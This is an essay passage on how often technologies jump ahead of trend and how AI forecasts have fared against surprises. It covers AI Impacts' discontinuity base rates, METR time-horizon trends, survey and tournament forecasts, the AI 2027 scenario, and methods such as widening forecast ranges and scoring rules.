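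The 0.1% estimate is uncertain because it depends on how the rates are averaged. AI Impacts calculated a rate for each trend and averaged the rates, so a short trend counts as much as one that covers millennia. Dividing all the discontinuities by all the years gives about 0.02%, but that figure includes thousands of years of sparse ancient data. Nine of the ten events happened after 1800, so the lower figure probably understates the modern rate.

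The 12 trends represent fewer than 12 independent cases. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three of them, because AI Impacts measured the tallest structures in several ways, and the *Great Eastern* accounts for two.

The bigger problem is that the researchers were looking for jumps, so they picked technologies that people already suspected of having one. This makes jumps look more common than they are, and AI Impacts therefore treats its rates as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends. Some errors could instead make the rates too low. The researchers examined many trends over only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside it. Their method also doesn't count progress that stops for a century and then catches up all at once, even though this would surprise forecasters at the time.

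The choice of measure affects the rate of discontinuities more than any of this. Sixteen of the trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, and averaged 4.6 discontinuities of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Builders can usually improve one feature a lot by sacrificing others, as the Paris Gun's designers did. Nuclear weapons made thousands of years of progress at the earlier pace in explosive power per unit of weight, but they weren't clearly a cheaper way to make an explosion. The three trends closest to measuring overall value, which accounted for cost, showed no discontinuities, although Grace warns that they were also the hardest to measure.

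High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) depends on cost as well as ability, so a sudden jump in one benchmark is more likely than an equally large jump to HLMI.

### Faster growth after a jump

Fifteen of the 38 trends changed speed sharply at least once, and in 14 of these a change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace made this count quickly and says somebody should check it before relying on it. If the count is right, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect fast progress to continue, instead of moving her old trend line up and keeping its slope.

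Someone who added 0.41 K a year to the 1987 superconductor temperature record of 93 K would have predicted 130 K in about 2077, but researchers passed that temperature in 1993. The aircraft speed record had been rising by 16 miles per hour a year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, broke it by a wide margin. After that it rose by 129 miles per hour a year.

The faster pace after a jump may not last. AI Impacts puts the later rate for superconductors at 5.7 K a year, which matches the rise from 35 K in 1986 to about 200 K in 2015. But the last part of that rise came from hydrogen sulphide under very high pressure, and Forgan wrote in 2011 that the record had been stuck about halfway to room temperature since the early 1990s. Similarly, Egyptian pyramids more than doubled in height within about a century after Djoser, but then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.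 A jump is therefore a reason to consider a much faster trend and to be less sure how long any trend will continue.

### A less selective sample

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by starting with 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't looking for jumps. He read about each one and relied on his own judgement, without requiring numerical data. He thought 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the list.

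Sempere then guessed that a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That leaves four in 50, or 8%, which he rounded to 10%. For technologies that did have a big discontinuity, he calculated an average wait of 88 years, or roughly a 1% chance a year. He counted from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later, and left out printing. Multiplying the 10% by the 1% gives a 0.1% chance a year for a technology picked at random, the same as AI Impacts' figure.

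The match between the two numbers is weaker evidence than it looks. The way AI Impacts chose its cases should make its number too high, so an unselected sample should give a lower one. Sempere's number also depends on a guess that a third would pass, and one person who is interested in jumps made all the judgements. An AI Impacts researcher partly checked that guess using the eight technologies that appeared on both lists. Sempere had marked seven of them as plausibly having a big discontinuity, and three of those seven had passed the stricter test. That is a little over 40%, not far from Sempere's third, but with only seven cases the closeness could easily be luck.

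Sempere raised the estimate for AI to a 30% chance of a large, robust discontinuity, at a rate of about 2% a year if it happened at all. He did so partly because GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity. He admitted that he hadn't reached these numbers in a principled way.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected to this example because OpenAI had relied on a scaling law, built a bigger model and got roughly the improvement it expected. Any jump would have been in how much the company spent, and Shah thought forecasters should treat that separately because they can estimate how far spending could suddenly rise. He imagined a secret American project that had run for five years at the scale of the Manhattan Project, costing about $1 trillion, when the largest known AI projects cost about $100 million. Even that ten-thousandfold increase would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead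 of the trend in computation at the time, which wouldn't have counted as even a ten-year discontinuity.

Shah's calculation shows a problem with measuring jumps in years of progress. When a field improves slowly, a modest gain can equal a century of progress at the previous rate. Effective compute has recently grown by a factor of about 10.7 a year, so a ten-year discontinuity would require a sudden gain of about 20-billion-fold. AI could therefore be transformed in a single year without anything that AI Impacts would call a jump.

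Another participant in the discussion replied that several of AI Impacts' discontinuities had also come from sudden investment, and that GPT-3 could have jumped in some ability, such as writing code, even if its predictions of text had improved smoothly. Shah accepted both as possible. He had only disputed the claim that GPT-3 was a discontinuity for language models, and he still thought it useful to distinguish a jump in spending from a jump in technology. The distinction helps forecasters because spending leaves evidence they can look for. Companies have since invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, which makes it much harder for a secret project to outspend everyone else.

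A more basic complaint was that almost anything looks continuous to someone who finds the right graph afterwards. Large ships improved gradually in Europe, but their arrival was a shock to the Aztecs. The base rates are still useful, but only for people who were already following the right trend. Others will be surprised more often than 0.1% a year.

### Scoring old forecasts

AI Impacts counted only progress that came early, so its rates can't be used to estimate how often expected progress never arrives. Studies that score complete lists of old forecasts can be used for this, because the lists include the forecasts that failed.

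In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel judge the forecasts for a study published in 2002. The panel thought about 80% of those on computers and communications had been good and timely, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields, which included artificial moons to light large areas at night and flying platforms for individuals. If "very likely" means a chance of 80% or more, Kahn and Wiener were about right on computing and badly overconfident about the other fields.

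Albright attributed the difference to steady, long-lasting trends in the cost and performance of chips, which made many computing products possible. Kahn and Wiener didn't need to know which inventions would keep those trends going. Their forecasts in other fields more often depended on a particular technology, which frequently didn't work or which nobody wanted to pay for.

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti found a similar pattern in 2018 when they asked experts to assess 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020. The forecasts were quite accurate overall, but those about gathering and processing information did significantly better than those about physical effects, such as those of weapons and vehicles. This result is more encouraging than Albright's, perhaps partly because armies plan decades ahead and can fund the technologies they predict.

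Both studies suggest that forecasts about computing deserve more trust than most. But the successful ones mainly predicted uses for cheaper and faster chips, so their success is weaker evidence for trusting forecasts of AGI, which may need more than that.

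## How forecasts of AI have fared against surprises

Some forecasts of AI have been too early and others too late. Some researchers expected a machine to fold laundry as well as a person by 2021, but this did not happen in time. A forecast that machines would produce publishable new mathematics in 2066 seems to be about forty years too late.

A forecast can miss because somebody finds a new method, companies spend more than anyone expected, the forecaster overlooked a trend that was already visible, or the test changed between the forecast and the result. It's worth working out which happened, because a forecaster can learn to look for existing trends but can't know what somebody will invent.

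### Contests with a deadline

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran a contest in which forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would get on four tests by the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. One of the tests, MATH, uses problems from American school competitions. The best system at the time solved about 7% of them.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
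|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something-Something V2 (actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had expected MATH scores to reach about 50% in 2025, so four years of expected progress took less than one. The score came from Google's Minerva, and both a bigger model and new methods contributed. Google made Minerva by taking PaLM, a far bigger model than GPT-3, and training it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Minerva wrote out its steps before answering, a technique researchers had described only five months earlier. Google also had it attempt each problem many times and took the most common answer. Without this voting, Minerva scored 33.6%, still more than twice the forecast.

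DeepMind's Gopher scored 60% on MMLU, already above the forecast, largely because it was bigger than earlier models. DeepMind then noticed that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. Its next model, Chinchilla, was a quarter of Gopher's size and reached 67.5% with the same amount of computation. Higher spending therefore explains at most the amount by which Gopher beat the forecast.

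The Forecasting Research Institute held a longer contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in 2022. Its 169 participants spent months arguing with each other and revising their forecasts. The median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments) expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median AI expert expected it in 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. The superforecasters had given about a 2% chance of this by the end of that year, and the experts about 9%.

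Both companies used language models that reason at length before answering. The first well-known model of this kind came out two years after the tournament, so a new method probably explains much of the forecasting error. But the result was no longer surprising by the time it happened, because DeepMind had come within one point of a gold medal in 2024 with a different system. Anyone who kept the 2035 date after that was ignoring good evidence.

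The institute's 2026 panel may also be underestimating progress. Its median expert expects AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century, but the institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that this expert's forecasts of AI progress are substantially too slow.

### The same questions six years apart

The AI Impacts surveys covered many more tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that 352 researchers, 21% of those contacted, answered the 2016 round, which asked about 32 milestones. In 2023 Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the respondents' median dates with what had happened. He counted six milestones that they had expected too early and six that they had expected too late. The dates in his table appear to show eight expected too early, though three of those were late by a year or less. Only one miss fell outside the respondents' 90% range. They had been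 almost sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

AI Impacts asked the same questions in the summer of 2022, and this time the forecasts did badly within a year. Nine milestones had happened sooner than the median respondent expected, and none later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening by then.

Part of the imbalance comes from when Alexander checked. The median dates in the 2022 survey were all 2024 or later, so in 2023 a milestone could be early but not yet late. The size of the errors is harder to explain this way. ChatGPT met five of the milestones three months after the survey closed, when respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years. Three others had been met before the survey began. For example, a poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the median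 respondent did not expect a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027.

An unforeseeable invention can't explain these respondents' error about poker, because the result was already three years old. Alexander suspects that many of them had no real model of progress and chose a wait that sounded about right for a task of that difficulty. Between the two surveys, their dates would have stayed the same if they had been consistent about the year, or moved six years later if they had been consistent about the wait. The median change was three years. These habits happened to produce good forecasts for several tasks in 2016 but bad ones in 2022.

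Some expected milestones were late because few people were working on them. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to beat the best StarCraft players by 2020. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players in 2019, and DeepMind then moved on to other projects. Angry Birds attracted far less money than StarCraft, yet respondents in both surveys expected it to be among the first tasks AI would master. They may have judged its difficulty correctly but overestimated how much anyone would pay to solve it.

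Mathematics produced the largest error. In 2016 the median respondent expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and in 2022 the date was 2037. If the recent AI proofs hold up, the first forecast was about 40 years late and the second about 11. The most striking claim, reported by thezvi in the November 2026 newsletter *AI #196*, is that the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof was originally 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

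One newsletter is weak evidence for this claim, and people still need to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original conjecture. If the proof is sound, the conjecture took 167 years to prove. At the start of 2026, Lindy's law would have given it about a 0.6% chance of being proved that year, close to the rate at which Davidson found that famous conjectures get resolved. One such proof doesn't discredit a 0.6% forecast, since that rate implies that about one conjecture in 170 is resolved each year. Several in one year would be much stronger evidence that the old rate no longer applies, now that mathematicians have a method they lacked when most of those conjectures were resolved.

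### Moving dates for human-level AI

Nobody can grade forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) yet, but how they have changed shows how forecasters respond to surprises. According to Grace and colleagues, the year by which the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. The 2023 survey moved it 13 years earlier, to 2047, and a later round by AI Impacts moved it to 2042.

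ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and both resulted from trends already under way. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence (2026)* puts the doubling time for leading models' training computation at five to six months from 2010 to 2024, which is at least fourfold growth per year. Researchers had also known since 2020 that language models improve smoothly with more computation. The methods that turned GPT-3 into a useful chatbot were new, but the respondents' large revision looks mostly like a delayed reaction to progress they could have followed as it happened.

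Forecasts didn't always move earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress (2022)* describes a 2019 survey that included some people who had also taken part in the 2016 round. Their combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small to rule out chance. Nothing that happened in AI between the two surveys obviously justified a 14-year delay.

On Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system fell from 2062 in 2020 to about 2031 by the start of 2025. It rose to about 2033 over the following year, and in July 2026 it was October 2032. The expected wait was therefore about six years both at the start of 2025 and a year and a half later.

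The forecast is hard to interpret partly because of what the question requires. The system must answer expert questions, pass programming interviews, convince judges that it is human and assemble a physical model. A language model could meet all the requirements except assembly, so slow progress in robotics may be delaying the forecast date. A forecaster who reads the change from 2031 to 2033 as disappointment with language models may be mistaken.

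### How far reasoning models broke the trend

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first prominent model trained to reason at length. The size of the surprise shows in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 135.9 with o1-preview, a gain of 5.9 points in about three months.

The index had been rising by about 7.9 points a year over the long run, so the 5.9-point gain was equal to about 0.75 years of progress. It came in a quarter of a year, which put o1-preview about half a year ahead of the long-run trend. But progress had been slower since GPT-4, at about 3.3 points a year. At that rate, the gain was equal to about 1.8 years of progress, which put o1-preview about a year and a half ahead.

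Neither figure is close to a ten-year discontinuity, which at 7.9 points a year would have required a sudden gain of about 80 points. o1-preview would therefore not count as a discontinuity under AI Impacts' definition, even though the model began one of the most important changes in recent AI.

The change in the rate of improvement mattered more than the jump. Epoch AI found that the index has since risen by about 15 points a year, nearly double the earlier pace. The jump put AI about four points above the old trend line, and the faster pace widened that gap by another four points in less than seven months. After three years at the new rate, the index would be more than 20 points above the old line, not counting the jump. Reasoning models may not explain all of the acceleration, because Epoch estimates that it began in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. That estimate is rough, though,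 since a model released a few months earlier or later could easily move it.

AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 with an error rate of 16.4%, down from winning rates of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. At the earlier pace of 2.4 percentage points a year, the 2012 drop would have taken about four years, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts found that it was less than ten years ahead whether one measures progress by the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse.

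After AlexNet, though, the error rate fell faster than before, reaching 3.6% in 2015. A forecaster who had accounted for the jump but assumed the earlier rate of improvement would have expected about 9%. The method was new to the contest, and when other teams adopted it they found many further improvements.

Computer chess also stayed close to its trend. AI Impacts examined the ratings of the best programs from 1984 to 2018 and found that the largest jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of progress at the previous rate.

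### The levelling-off that didn't come

Early in 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania questioned whether METR's time horizons were really growing exponentially. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

h(d) = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, d is the model's release date and γ is the ceiling that the horizon approaches. The two δ values set the curve's steepness and position. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, where h is half of γ. The researchers placed this point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Models from around then had horizons of about 100 minutes, so the curve implied that horizons would level off at roughly three and a half hours.

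METR had already measured a longer time horizon. It added Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, according to the update log in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On its original tasks, METR estimated a horizon of nearly 5 hours, but the uncertainty ranged from less than 2 hours to 21, so this result alone couldn't rule out the curve. Eleven days after the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon it later corrected to about 12 hours.

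That figure is uncertain too. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes when estimated only from tasks that had never been public. Ignoring the model's failures on very short tasks gave 9 hours. Treating every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task lowered recent estimates by only 10% to 15%. The lowest of these results is still twice the curve's ceiling.

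The usual exponential forecast would have been just as far off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. With METR's original doubling time of seven months, the leading model would have reached about three and a half hours a year later. But models released since 2024 had been improving much faster, with a doubling time of 109 days on the original tasks, a figure METR published in January 2026. At that rate, the horizon would have reached about ten hours. Ge and colleagues' S-curve therefore missed mainly because of a trend that was already in the data, and a new method isn't needed to explain the miss.

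Ge and colleagues fitted the curve in a way that made this mistake easier to make. They minimised the squared error in minutes, so an error of ten minutes counted the same for GPT-2, which could do only tasks of a few seconds, as for GPT-5. The last few models therefore determined most of the curve. On this measure the S-curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison favours the S-curve because METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon and because the S-curve has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledged both problems.

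METR gives a more general reason to distrust S-curve fits. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Forecasters usually need to see a trend slow before they can estimate where it will stop.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which a system's horizon depends on its basic language ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning. Each part follows its own S-curve. Reasoning is still rising as basic ability levels off, so their product can keep growing roughly exponentially until neither has much room left to improve. They estimated that basic ability had passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. This model stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

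By November there was still no sign of a plateau on tasks that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment et al., 2026) describes how METR extended its tests with much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But the prediction of a plateau assumed no further breakthrough as large as reasoning. AI companies keep many methods secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the forecasting model was wrong or a new breakthrough kept the trend going.

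The researchers said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They were right that the data couldn't guarantee continued growth, but their S-curve was fragile in the same way. Astral Codex Ten compares it to older predictions that a trend was about to level off. The *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly forecast that growth in new solar power would stall, and United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates would stabilise. In each case the forecasters were right that the trend had to end, but had little evidence for their timing.

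### When the test changes

A forecast can also become right or wrong because somebody changes the test. In January 2026 METR (2026) released a new version of its time-horizon tests, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31. The estimated horizon of the original GPT-4 fell by 35%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. A forecast of 200 minutes for GPT-5 would have looked much too high on the old version and slightly too low on the new one.

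The new tests also made progress look faster. They shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models that METR had measured with both versions. A doubling of the horizon on the old tests corresponded to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new ones. By that estimate, an eightfold increase on the old tests would be a twelvefold increase on the new ones, so the measured increase could be 50% higher than forecast even if the models improved exactly as expected. Because the comparison covers only seven models, the true difference between the scales could be much smaller or larger.

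Forecasters can't easily check these results against other sources. Costa collected 71 measurements related to AI progress, 52 of them from METR. His collection wasn't meant to be complete, but it suggests that several forecasts based on different charts may rely on the same tasks and assumptions.

Even when the tests stay the same, equal increases in time horizon may not mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems. METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs, but they estimated the relationship from the data. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although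 both are tenfold increases.

Time horizons therefore probably exaggerate the break in the trend around the end of 2024, and with it the contribution of reasoning models. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes. Nine months later Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, reached an hour. More than half of that increase, on a logarithmic scale, fell in the range where progress is easy. Time horizons don't exaggerate the progress from one hour to 12 in the same way, because difficulty rises more steadily above 30 minutes.

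METR's tasks also have clear answers, unlike much real work. Newsroom America reports that METR's November tests included designing new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the AI systems' designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. A forecaster who had extended the trend in coding to this sort of work would have overestimated how well the systems would do.

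OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents succeed at the company's own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October rates put the 50% horizon at around two or three hours, whereas METR had put the best model's horizon at 16 hours or more in the spring. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, and OpenAI's success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

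### How AI 2027 has done

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story of how AI might develop. In it, AI systems come close to automating all coding in early 2027 and become superintelligent within about a year. Lifland explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in early 2024. His median had moved later by the time they published, but changing the dates would have meant rewriting much of the story. They still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years, though many readers took the title as a stronger claim.

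Early progress was slower than the scenario predicted. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the forum user tdko pointed out that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, was about 75%, while the scenario predicted 85% by the end of that month. GPT-5 completed 25-minute tasks 80% of the time. On one of the scenario's curves, the length of tasks that AI could complete at that rate reached four hours by the end of 2025. In May 2026, METR's figure for the preview of Mythos was still only a little over three hours.

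AI 2027 predicted faster progress for 2025 than its authors found when they graded its predictions early the next year. They estimated that progress on the measures they could quantify had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, the 23 months between publication and March 2027 would become about 35, moving near-complete automation of coding to the spring of 2028. The main reason for the gap seems to be that they expected the existing trend in time horizons to accelerate sooner than it did; the gap did not come from an expected invention failing to arrive.

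In the scenario, AI made progress in AI software 1.5 times as fast in early 2026. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which thezvi considers several months ahead of the scenario. The estimate also exceeded the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast for the year.

These speed-ups are slightly different quantities. The scenario compares software progress with what people would have achieved alone, whereas METR compared the growth in Anthropic's test scores with an earlier period. METR also warns in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Infobae reports that Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. Research can evidently speed up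 a good deal before AI can do whole projects by itself, so a forecaster could be right about one and wrong about the other.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the *AI 2027* scenario remains far too optimistic about real work. From June to October 2026, the length of research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than either the scenario or an extension of METR's trend implied. He attributes the gap to tests that leave out the messier parts of a job. This is a fair criticism of reading time horizons as a measure of what AI can do in an office, but a weaker criticism of METR's trend, which was a good guide to the tasks it covered.

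Lifland had a different regret, which was that the scenario probably included too few surprises. The authors knew that choosing the most likely outcome every month leaves surprises out, and they had tried to correct for it. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, for example, the most likely forecast for any month is that it won't happen. A scenario written this way will never include the event, although it has an 84% chance of happening at least once in five years.

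## How forecasters can allow for surprises

One way to allow for surprises, suggested by Lifland's regret about *AI 2027*, is to add them at random. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a five-year scenario should contain about two. Forecasters could roll dice to choose the months, then make up an event for each. This would give the story a more realistic pace. The drawback, which Lifland mentioned to AXRP, is that critics can pick out any one of the events and call it very unlikely, and they'll probably be right.

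Most forecasters want a date, not a story, and for that they have to examine the assumptions behind it.

### Assumptions and altered histories

The easiest method is to list everything that must be true for the forecast to be correct. Some assumptions are easy to miss because they are built into the mathematics. For example, the AI Futures Project models the share of coding tasks that AI can automate as an S-curve. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, the curve would approach full automation without reaching it, so people would always do some important coding better than AI. The modellers think that is unrealistic, so they set the ceiling above 100%. Stating this choice lets critics challenge it directly, rather than only object to the forecast date.

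In 2012 Stuart Armstrong suggested a test for models that extend a pattern without explaining what causes it. He called such a model counterfactually resilient if it would still have held after plausible changes to the past.

Moore's law does fairly well on this test, since losing any one engineer would hardly have changed the curve. The record for superconducting temperature does badly, because it might have stayed at 23 K for years longer if Bednorz hadn't come across a French article about catalysts, and a forecaster would then have drawn a very different trend line.

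METR's time horizons fall somewhere in between. Suppose OpenAI had developed reasoning models two years later, and horizons had kept doubling every seven months instead of every four. Over those two years, they would have grown about 11-fold instead of 64-fold. A forecaster would then start from a much shorter horizon and expect slower growth. The date she predicted would depend heavily on when OpenAI developed reasoning models, which is a good reason to distrust a narrow range of dates based on the trend we actually observed.

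The check takes an afternoon, but nobody can look up what would have happened in an alternative history. A forecaster who likes her model can therefore choose histories in which it still works. Passing the check also shows only that the trend didn't depend on luck in the past. A shortage of chips or money could still end it next year.

Past data may not settle even the basic shape of a trend. Lifland thinks each doubling of the time horizon will take less progress than the last, because AI should eventually beat people at tasks of any length. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time of the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after d/(1 − r) months. The table assumes a first doubling of four months.

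| Each doubling takes | Time for six doublings | Time until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| as long as the last | 24 months | never |
| 99% as long | 23 months | 33 years |
| 95% as long | 21 months | 6 years 8 months |
| 90% as long | 19 months | 3 years 4 months |

After six doublings, the four curves are at most five months apart, a gap that is easy to miss in noisy data, but their later dates differ by decades. Lifland told AXRP that the curve's shape was very hard to set. He estimated how much harder it is to go from one-minute to five-minute tasks than from 100-year to 500-year tasks, without checking what his estimates implied for the curve. He then chose the curve that best fitted those estimates, giving a little weight to past data.

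This is a good habit because it stops a forecaster from picking the date first and the assumptions afterwards, but it doesn't make the answers right. Lifland gave accelerating curves a 45% chance in his first model. He raised this to 90% in the next, mostly because of the argument about tasks of any length.

### Correcting for mistakes nobody has found

A forecaster can also assume that her model contains unknown errors and adjust for them. Lifland did this in December 2025, when he moved his median for the automated coder from the model's result of late 2030 to mid-2032. The AI Futures Project reports that he also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

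His main reason was experience with the team's earlier model, which was published with *AI 2027* and gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland had set his own median later, at 2030, in case the model was wrong, and it was. The modellers had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, but improvements get harder to find. They had also left out the computing power that experiments need, and made a programming error that exaggerated how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. Fixing these problems and revising some other estimates made the date in a typical run of the model about five years later.

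In December Lifland moved his median later again. He thought unknown mistakes justified a smaller correction this time, because the team had tested the new model more thoroughly. His worry about training data accounted for some of the rest of the shift.

He adjusted another of the model's results in the opposite direction. The model gave a 43% chance that AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence in less than three years, and he raised this to 60%. He expected unknown mistakes to make the model's forecast too fast for this stage as well, but he could name things the model left out that would speed it up, such as AI designing and manufacturing better chips. This adjustment is easier to defend than the one to the median, which rests on mistakes nobody has found, because critics can examine the reasons for it, for example by asking how much faster chip production would really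 get.

Events in 2026 were evidence against the later date. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. It also moved Lifland's median about a year and a half earlier, roughly the amount Lifland had added in December. The team moved its dates slightly earlier again in August.

METR's report on Anthropic then caused a much larger change. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland's median for an AI that can do all AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027. The whole team now thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Such a system would also have to do all the coding, so if the team is right, coding automation will arrive near the early end of the range Lifland gave in December, when he gave it a 10% chance of happening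 by mid-2027.

Lifland's earlier correction would also look worse, because December 2028, the date from the model with the programming error, would turn out closer than the 2030 he chose instead. The model was wrong in the ways he feared, but progress was also faster than he expected, and the two errors partly cancelled. Forecasters who learn only from the errors they find in their own models will therefore tend to correct for the last surprise.

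thezvi puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also complains that forecasters shouldn't have needed METR's report to recognize the acceleration, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing it for months.

His complaint suggests that forecasters should check whether they expect their own forecasts to move in a particular direction. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance, but thinks next month's news is equally likely to leave that figure unchanged or raise it to 60%. Her forecast should already be 50%, the average of the two. In December Kokotajlo wrote in the AI Futures Project's post that he had private information, would revisit his forecast within a few months, and expected to move it earlier. By this reasoning he should have moved it at least partly in December.

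### What a wider range does

Kokotajlo instead allowed for unknown errors by keeping the model's median and spreading his probability further in both directions. He gave a 9% chance that AI would transform things dramatically by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. Widening a forecast changes what it implies for people who have to act on it, even if the median stays the same.

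Suppose a forecaster's median estimate of the wait for AGI is five years, with an 80% chance that it falls between two and a half years and ten. She decides she has been overconfident and widens the 80% range to between 15 months and 20 years, keeping the same median. If her forecast follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of AGI within two years rises from about 5% to 20%. The chance of waiting more than ten years also rises, from 10% to 26%, and the average wait goes from just under six years to nine. Someone deciding whether to act this year should therefore be more worried than before, even though the average wait is now about three years longer for anyone planning around it.

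Widening a forecast's range doesn't show whether its median is too early or too late. To judge that, a forecaster has to consider what her model leaves out. Many models extend current methods, which leaves out breakthroughs and may make their dates too late. Many of these models also assume that every necessary step will go well, which leaves out obstacles and may make their dates too early.

A forecaster can't protect herself by making her range as wide as possible, because good scoring rules penalise that. One common rule gives a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability she gave to the year the event happened. Suppose three forecasters agree that an event will happen sometime in the next 50 years. The first gives a 90% chance that it will happen in the first ten, the second 50%, and the third, who spreads her probability evenly over all 50 years, 20%. The table shows their average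 penalties (lower is better).

| How often such events really fall in the first ten years | 90% forecast | 50% forecast | 20% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 50% of the time | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| 20% of the time | 5.3 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

The third forecaster always scores 3.9. She is never badly wrong, but she does worst of the three when the event is likely to come early. The first forecaster, who gave a 90% chance that the event would come in the first ten years, beats her if it does so more than about 58% of the time. The second forecaster is never far behind the best. A forecaster who doesn't know how much to trust her model can therefore widen its range moderately without doing much worse.

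### Milestones that give warning

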